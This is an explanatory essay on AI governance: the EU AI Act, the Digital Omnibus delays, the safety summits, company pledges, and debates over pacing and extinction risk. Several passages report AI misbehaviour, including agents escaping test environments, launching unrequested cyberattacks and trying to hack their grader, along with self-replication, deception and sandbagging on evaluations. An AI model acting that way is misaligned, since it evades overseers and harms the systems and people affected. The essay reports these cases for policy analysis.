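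Before selling the software, the company must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, including this one, the company assesses itself. It checks its procedures and documentation, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. Outside assessors are used for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, whose own safety laws already require them.

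Authorities also presume that a company that follows official European standards complies with the requirements those standards cover. This gives the engineers and companies who write the standards unusual influence. For example, if they decide how much bias is acceptable in a test, they help decide what equality means in practice.

The city must then carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the software. The city describes how it will use the software and how often, who could be affected and how the software might harm them. It explains who will oversee the software and how people can complain if something goes wrong. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Banks that score borrowers have the same duty, but most private employers that use hiring software do not.

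Nobody has to approve the city's assessment, and the Act does not expressly require the city to abandon the software if the assessment finds a serious danger. The assessment could still be useful in court, because a city that recorded a danger and ignored it would find it hard to argue that it did not know.

Once the software is in use, trained staff must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The city must tell claimants that it uses the software. If the city refuses a tenant's claim, she can ask what role the software played and what the main reasons for the decision were, and she can complain to the market surveillance authority. The company must report serious incidents, which can include breaches of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. The Act does not entitle the tenant to compensation, so she would have to seek that under other laws.

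### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The current timetable is:

| Date | What applies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | None |
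| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of artificial content by generators already on sale before August 2026 | Four months later |
| 2 December 2027 | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 16 months later |
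| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 12 months later |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | None |

The two new bans have therefore just begun to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, counts ten bans, while the European Commission groups the new ones together and counts nine. The ban on intimate images covers tools made to produce them, as well as more general systems that can foreseeably do so if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions.

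Lawmakers explained the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards were late. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

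The delay also means that the duties will cover fewer systems, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin. If the company sells its first copy of the benefits software in November 2027, the city has until August 2030 to comply. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system that month may never have to comply unless the design changes significantly. The European Union also made clear that the exemption covers new copies of an unchanged model. Developers therefore have an incentive to release systems before the deadline and then leave them unchanged, even if an update would make them fairer.

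Some of the smaller amendments also affect rights. The city can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a thorough privacy assessment may barely consider whether a wrongly refused tenant will be evicted. Equality bodies and other rights authorities now request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, though they can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

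More developers and users of AI are also allowed to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A city can hardly check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which claimants belong to that minority. The right to equality conflicts with the right to privacy in such cases, and lawmakers had to decide how far to limit one right to protect the other.

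Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought more time. Someone who supports strict rules could make almost the opposite complaint, that the tenant must wait another 16 months for protection. Both complaints are fair, because a company expecting lighter rules still faces most of the original ones, and the delay does nothing for people whom AI harms in the meantime. The delay also weakens the EU's commitment under the Framework Convention. The EU had promised to apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, and only two months later it postponed many of the relevant duties.

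### Should the law weigh a right like a cost?

While the Commission was drafting its proposal, Fanny Hidvegi, Daniel Leufer and Estelle Massé of Access Now argued in *The EU Should Regulate AI on the Basis of Rights, Not Risks* (2021) that people's rights are not negotiable and do not depend on how risky a use is. They wanted developers and users of AI to show, before deploying a system, that it would not violate human rights. The Act's prohibitions come closest to this, but the Act puts most other uses into risk categories and lets companies decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

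The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski added practical objections to risk regulation in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Risk regulators tend to try to fix a technology and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. Their methods work best for measurable harms. Risk regulation can also make political choices look technical, and it does not usually compensate the people who were harmed.

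Suppose the benefits software would wrongly stop payments to 200 tenants a year. Interviewing people before stopping their payments would prevent 180 of these mistakes and cost €150,000. If an analyst values each mistake at €500, the interviews fail a cost-benefit test because they prevent only €90,000 of harm. A human rights court would instead ask whether the city could achieve its aim while interfering less with people's rights. A city that spends tens of millions of euros on housing benefit might find it hard to argue that €150,000 was too much.

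Defenders of risk-based law can reply that the analyst put too low a cost on each mistake. The interviews pass the test if a mistake costs more than about €833, and a single eviction can easily cost far more. Defenders can also point out that duties must be proportionate. If every spam filter needed the same paperwork as the benefits software, small companies would struggle and inspectors would have less time for dangerous systems. UNESCO's Recommendation lists proportionality as a principle, and the Framework Convention scales its measures to risk.

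Courts also weigh competing interests when they apply human rights law. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The claimants relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, so they did not need an AI law. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, and that the system was not transparent enough to check.

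The claim that a right should never be weighed is too strong. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, but governments may limit many others for good reasons. The critics have a stronger argument about who does the weighing. In the Dutch case, independent judges did it after hearing from the people affected, and the government had to justify itself. Under the AI Act, the company that wants to sell the software usually makes the first judgment, and the tenant has no part in it. A risk-based law could keep its categories and still reduce this problem, for instance by requiring independent assessments and consultation with tenants.

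Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made a related criticism in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argued that the Act wrongly equates an AI system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, they concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what its law could achieve. They warned that people might trust systems that did not deserve it, or distrust ones that did.

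In the city's case, the company might correctly judge that 200 mistakes a year are acceptable compared with the errors human caseworkers make. A tenant could still have good reason to distrust the system if the city hides its mistakes or takes a year to answer appeals. The Act partly addresses this through monitoring, explanations and complaints. But the CE mark shows only that the company has declared that its product meets the legal requirements, not that the city will treat people well.

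### Extinction and the right to life

The right to life requires governments to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, as well as to refrain from killing them, according to General Comment 36 (2018) of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies, which is relevant to the danger of extinction because it has no identifiable victim yet. The comment mentions climate change and nuclear weapons, but not superintelligence.

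Courts have applied a similar duty to dangerous industries. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. An expert report had warned of the danger almost two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. A lawyer could argue by analogy that once experts have warned governments about losing control of AI, those governments must at least investigate and regulate the most capable systems.

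The analogy is imperfect, because scientists understood how methane explodes and inspectors could examine the tip, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction and how likely that is. The court also does not expect governments to bear an impossible or disproportionate burden. The right to life could therefore support inspections or safety research on fairly modest evidence, but a worldwide halt to AI development would need much more evidence.

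In a 2018 book chapter, the German legal scholar Silja Voeneky proposed human rights as a basis for governing existential and global catastrophic risks. Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky suggested in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023) that rights forbidding harmful acts, such as killing, could form the basis for both international regulation and technical limits on what future AI systems do.

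Governments already accept most of these rights, at least on paper, so under their proposal governments would not first have to agree on a complete theory of human values. But the proposal does not solve the alignment problem, because engineers would still have to make a system recognise when an action would violate someone's right to life and reliably refrain from it, including in untested situations.

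Human rights also support only part of Bostrom's case. Everyone alive today has a right to life, but it is doubtful that the future people in his calculation have a right to be born. A government that relied on human rights would therefore have strong reasons to prevent extinction, but not the almost unlimited reasons that follow from adding up future lives.

Going to court would also be difficult. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It accepted the complaint of an association of older women but rejected those of four individual members, because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough. It decided the case under the right to private and family life and did not rule on the right to life. Someone who fears extinction from AI would find it even harder to bring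 a case, because the danger is common to everyone and has no measurable sign comparable to rising temperatures.

Human rights would also limit what governments could do to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom and his colleagues had considered intensive surveillance of everyone as a last resort. A government that wanted such powers would have to show that they were necessary, that less intrusive measures would not work, and that courts could stop officials from abusing them.

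## How extinction risk returned to governments' agendas, from 2023

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model. By the company's account, it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam. The previous model had scored in about the bottom tenth. Ministers who knew AI as software that assessed defendants or classified faces could now talk to a program that wrote essays, computer code and legal arguments.

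Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's 2015 letter had contained no requests to governments. The 2023 signatories also asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

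No leading laboratory paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, judged that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argued that the models of the time could not deceive anyone well or act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research. But the signatories had also wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that independent auditors could check, work that did not require a more capable model.

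In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but no longer did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter, did not sign it.

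People who signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 admitted to a fear of extinction, which the 2015 letter about research had not required. They did not have to endorse a policy, a date or a probability, so politicians could quote the statement in support of almost anything.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the warning about extinction from AI in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She then proposed guardrails, a global panel of experts similar to the UN's climate panel, and access to Europe's supercomputers for AI start-ups. Her main guardrail was the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted mostly to make products safe and protect rights. The warning thus added urgency to that law, and also to a supercomputer plan that would help some developers work faster.

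Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he did not think people should lose sleep over it. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Seven years earlier, the White House had advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little influence on policy.

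Much of the rest was consistent with the European expert group's views. The governments began by calling for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and they described fairness, privacy, transparency and human rights as critically important. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they set no limit on any model. Instead, they promised to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to each country.

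When governments met in Seoul in May 2024, their clearest text on loss of control came from ministers rather than leaders. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration by leaders from ten countries and the EU, which puts safety alongside innovation and inclusivity and does not discuss loss of control. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also acknowledged a need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

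The ministers also planned to work out the level at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds.

The following February, participants in the AI Action Summit in Paris issued the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which contains no thresholds. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. They wrote more about energy, jobs and poorer countries' access to AI.

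According to Business Standard, 58 countries signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

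New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The participants' declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "catastrophic". On safety, the participants said that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The published list has 89 endorsers, though Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

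| Text | Catastrophic or severe harm | Loss of control | United States, Britain and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm | Problems of control and alignment | All three |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Absent | Absent | United States and Britain |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Severe" risks, including chemical and biological weapons | Evading oversight, self-copying, misalignment | United States and Britain |
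| Paris, 2025 | Absent | Absent | China |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | All three |

The hosts' priorities explain much of this. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, while France and India organised theirs around investment, access and development, which matter more to most of the countries they invited. India and China endorsed the 2023 text, which warned of catastrophe, and the 2026 text, which did not, and could have done so without changing their views. The American position did change, because voters elected a different president.

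### What the companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, made a firmer promise than any government did. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

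Suppose a company decides it will not tolerate a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It tests a new model during training and before release. If the model comes close to that threshold, the company can remove dangerous material from the training data, block certain requests, or protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. It then judges how much risk is left, and it has promised to stop if there is still too much.

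Each company chooses its own threshold, though the text calls for advice from governments and other trusted outsiders. It also decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. A careless company could set the threshold so high that no model ever reached it. The signatories said that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but gave no one the power to assess this. They also left each company to decide whether loss of control was among its severe risks.

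More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025. There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British testers access, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

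Anthropic later dropped its own pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, had told Time magazine in February 2026 that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. He may be right, but every company that signed in Seoul could use the same reasoning. The text they signed lets them change their approach if they publicly explain why, so it is unclear whether a company that withdraws such a pledge has broken its word.

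### Testing institutes and a reporting rule

After the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute and that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists the institute's original functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with other countries and companies. The example it gives of testing is analysing training data for bias.

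The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus gave up topics from the trustworthiness tradition but kept working on loss of control, one of the concerns of Bletchley. That July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners in government and industry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that leading models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

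The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in November 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told the new centre to test for "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This wording leaves the argument about superintelligence largely outside the centre's remit, because a test can show that a model helps with hacking but not that a future model would take over.

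President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had come closer to that argument. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control through deception. Until officials set better criteria, these requirements applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

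A company can estimate that figure before it starts. For a typical language model, it multiplies six by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and by the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

The company would have had to report that model, but not one with half as many parameters trained on the same data. The rule was easy to apply, but computation is only a rough guide to danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the main federal duty to report on such models.

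Bengio's scientific report for the summits continued after the change of government, and it became more detailed as the summits' declarations became vaguer about the danger. In the second edition, published just before the New Delhi summit, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise tests. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

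In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Amodei describes the worst of these cases, which is named after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them.

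Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the agents had met two of the safety report's three conditions for loss of control. They had shown a tendency to act against people's intentions and had found the access to do it. Amodei worries about the third condition, capability. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet.

### A ban or a slower pace

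In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had already asked for much more than a pause. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama; and Prince Harry. This range shows that the worry no longer belonged to one profession or party, but it is weak evidence that the worry is correct, because most of the signatories had no special knowledge of AI.

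The next warnings came from inside the companies. On 6 September 2026, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

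Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sets out Coxon's argument more carefully. Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, not fake. He thought his colleagues saw the danger and carried on because a rival would otherwise go faster, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

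The percentage is Hubinger's personal belief, not an experimental result. His second statement is better evidence, because he is in charge of the work and well placed to know whether a plan exists.

Amodei published his essay on pacing a few days later. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, citing the Hugging Face incident and the growing share of AI research that AI does itself. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

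The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman helps to show why he started with evaluators. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leading company could not raise its safety level above 0.4 without its rival cutting corners to overtake it. If evaluators could guarantee that neither company went below 0.85, the rival could no longer win that way, and the leader could choose total safety. But if another company as strong as the rival stayed outside the agreement, the leader would be back at 0.4. A Chinese laboratory could be that company, which is why the plan ends with global coordination.

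In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This promise is weaker than the one in Seoul because nobody outside the company can tell when its leaders have changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

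### Who should set the pace?

President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, while the EU called for global rules (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, quotes Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Vice President Vance said Americans should not be scared. He found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse".

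Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared some of this suspicion, though from a very different position. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leading company keeps its lead if every company slows down by the same amount, and Amodei wrote that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. Vance concluded that the government should be careful about regulating, while Karpf concluded that it should not leave the companies to regulate themselves.

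Their suspicion is reasonable, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's plan although their companies were behind Anthropic, which is hard to explain if the plan was only a way to protect Anthropic's lead. Coxon gave up his career in AI and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Not every company stood to gain from a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips developers would need, told them to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

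On 29 September Trump brought the two camps together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes the accord's vague reference to future laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

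On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, which explains the label on NIST's draft guide in November. The order made Bostrom's word the American government's name for every AI system, including spam filters, although Trump does not worry about the danger the word used to describe.

Huang told the White House meeting that "Safety is how trust is earned". The European Commission had made much the same commercial argument in 2018. By the time of the meeting, Anthropic had warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of, so the warning is weaker evidence of fear than it looks.

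### A yardstick, a lawsuit and China

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wanted laboratories to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

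Such limits need a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is:

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 4

This means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. An advantage of the measure is that developers already use it.

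Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. An agent can become much better at hacking this way without predicting text any better. This last objection is the most serious, because a limit on the wrong measure could encourage a more dangerous kind of training. Goal misspecification often starts with rewards, as in the experiment where models learned to convince their evaluators.

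Any agreement between laboratories also faces a legal obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American law lets each company slow down on its own but generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the fact that several executives praised the same essay may not be enough to show this.

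Whether or not the lawsuit succeeds, it exposes a real conflict. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended that rivals build trust and coordinate, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating at their customers' expense. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. If the government set the pace of development by law, the companies would not need their own agreement.

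US talks with China have produced little in writing. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

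A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack. It does nothing to slow either country's laboratories.

### What Bostrom and Dafoe had asked for

Amodei's case for pacing resembles Bostrom's 2002 idea of "differential technological development", which meant developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. It is also similar to a conjecture Dafoe mentioned in 2017, that developers could make a system safe if they had time to test it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His speed limit on self-improvement has a precedent in the Asilomar principles, which called for strict controls on self-improving systems. Dafoe had also asked how inspectors could check a laboratory's safety without helping its rivals. Embedded evaluators are a practical attempt to do this, provided they keep what they learn confidential.

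The October 2025 signatories' demand for a ban is new. In 2018 Bostrom and colleagues wanted the world to reach safe superintelligence soon, and Dafoe considered stopping AI politically infeasible. Amodei still holds something like their position. The signatories' condition of public support, which would let the public refuse superintelligence, is also new. Bostrom and colleagues had instead offered people whom developers put at risk a share in the gains.

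Governments have created some things that the early agendas barely described, such as public institutes that test models before release. They have done much less about international control. They have started only on the weakest of the four kinds of world body that Dafoe imagined, one that would set safety standards. Recent calls for limits also put less weight on sharing AI's wealth and on the treatment of digital minds than the early agendas did, and none takes up Bostrom's suggestion of attacking a country that refuses to regulate.

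The people making the argument about extinction risk have changed most. In 2018 they were mainly a few researchers who depended on sympathetic donors. By 2026 they included executives and scientists at the leading laboratories, and politicians such as Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Dafoe had moved to DeepMind by then. The laboratories' staff know more about the systems than Bostrom could have known in 2014, but many also own shares in the companies that build those systems. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, a month before the ministers in Seoul wrote about misalignment.

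## How catastrophic risk and loss of control entered legislation, from 2023

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted applications into four risk tiers, as Al-Maamari describes, so an official had to know what a system was for before deciding which rules applied. This scheme did not suit a model that could draft a cover letter, a diagnosis or a computer virus.

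After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators reached a deal in December, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. It would require all developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to address "systemic risk" as well.

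Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, repeats the wording of the Bletchley summit's declaration about control and "alignment with human intent". Lawmakers attributed the concern to "international approaches". Misalignment thus entered European law through a diplomatic text, without anyone having to settle the argument about superintelligence.

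### Which models pose systemic risk

A model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Officials cannot easily judge that in advance, so lawmakers added a computation threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

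The Act mainly requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models from theft and tampering. The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Bengio chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter with Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

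Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign is still bound by the duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", under the provision quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

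The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists possible causes including misalignment, self-replication, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking. Bostrom had anticipated several of these in his 2012 argument about instrumental convergence.

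Every signatory must examine the risks of loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider a longer list of other dangers, such as discrimination and environmental damage, but may judge that these are not systemic for their models. The drafters gave extreme risks more prominence than the academic literature did. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* sorted the risks in 86 documents into 13 unranked categories, including control, discrimination, democracy and the economy.

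A signatory first writes a framework that divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers of capability. For loss of control, a company might put a model in the first tier if it can copy itself in a simplified test, in the second if it can do so on a realistic network, and in the third if it can also hide the copy from people looking for it. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do, and the company must estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

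The company then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its evaluators should have access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time to test them. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. The evaluators must try to minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

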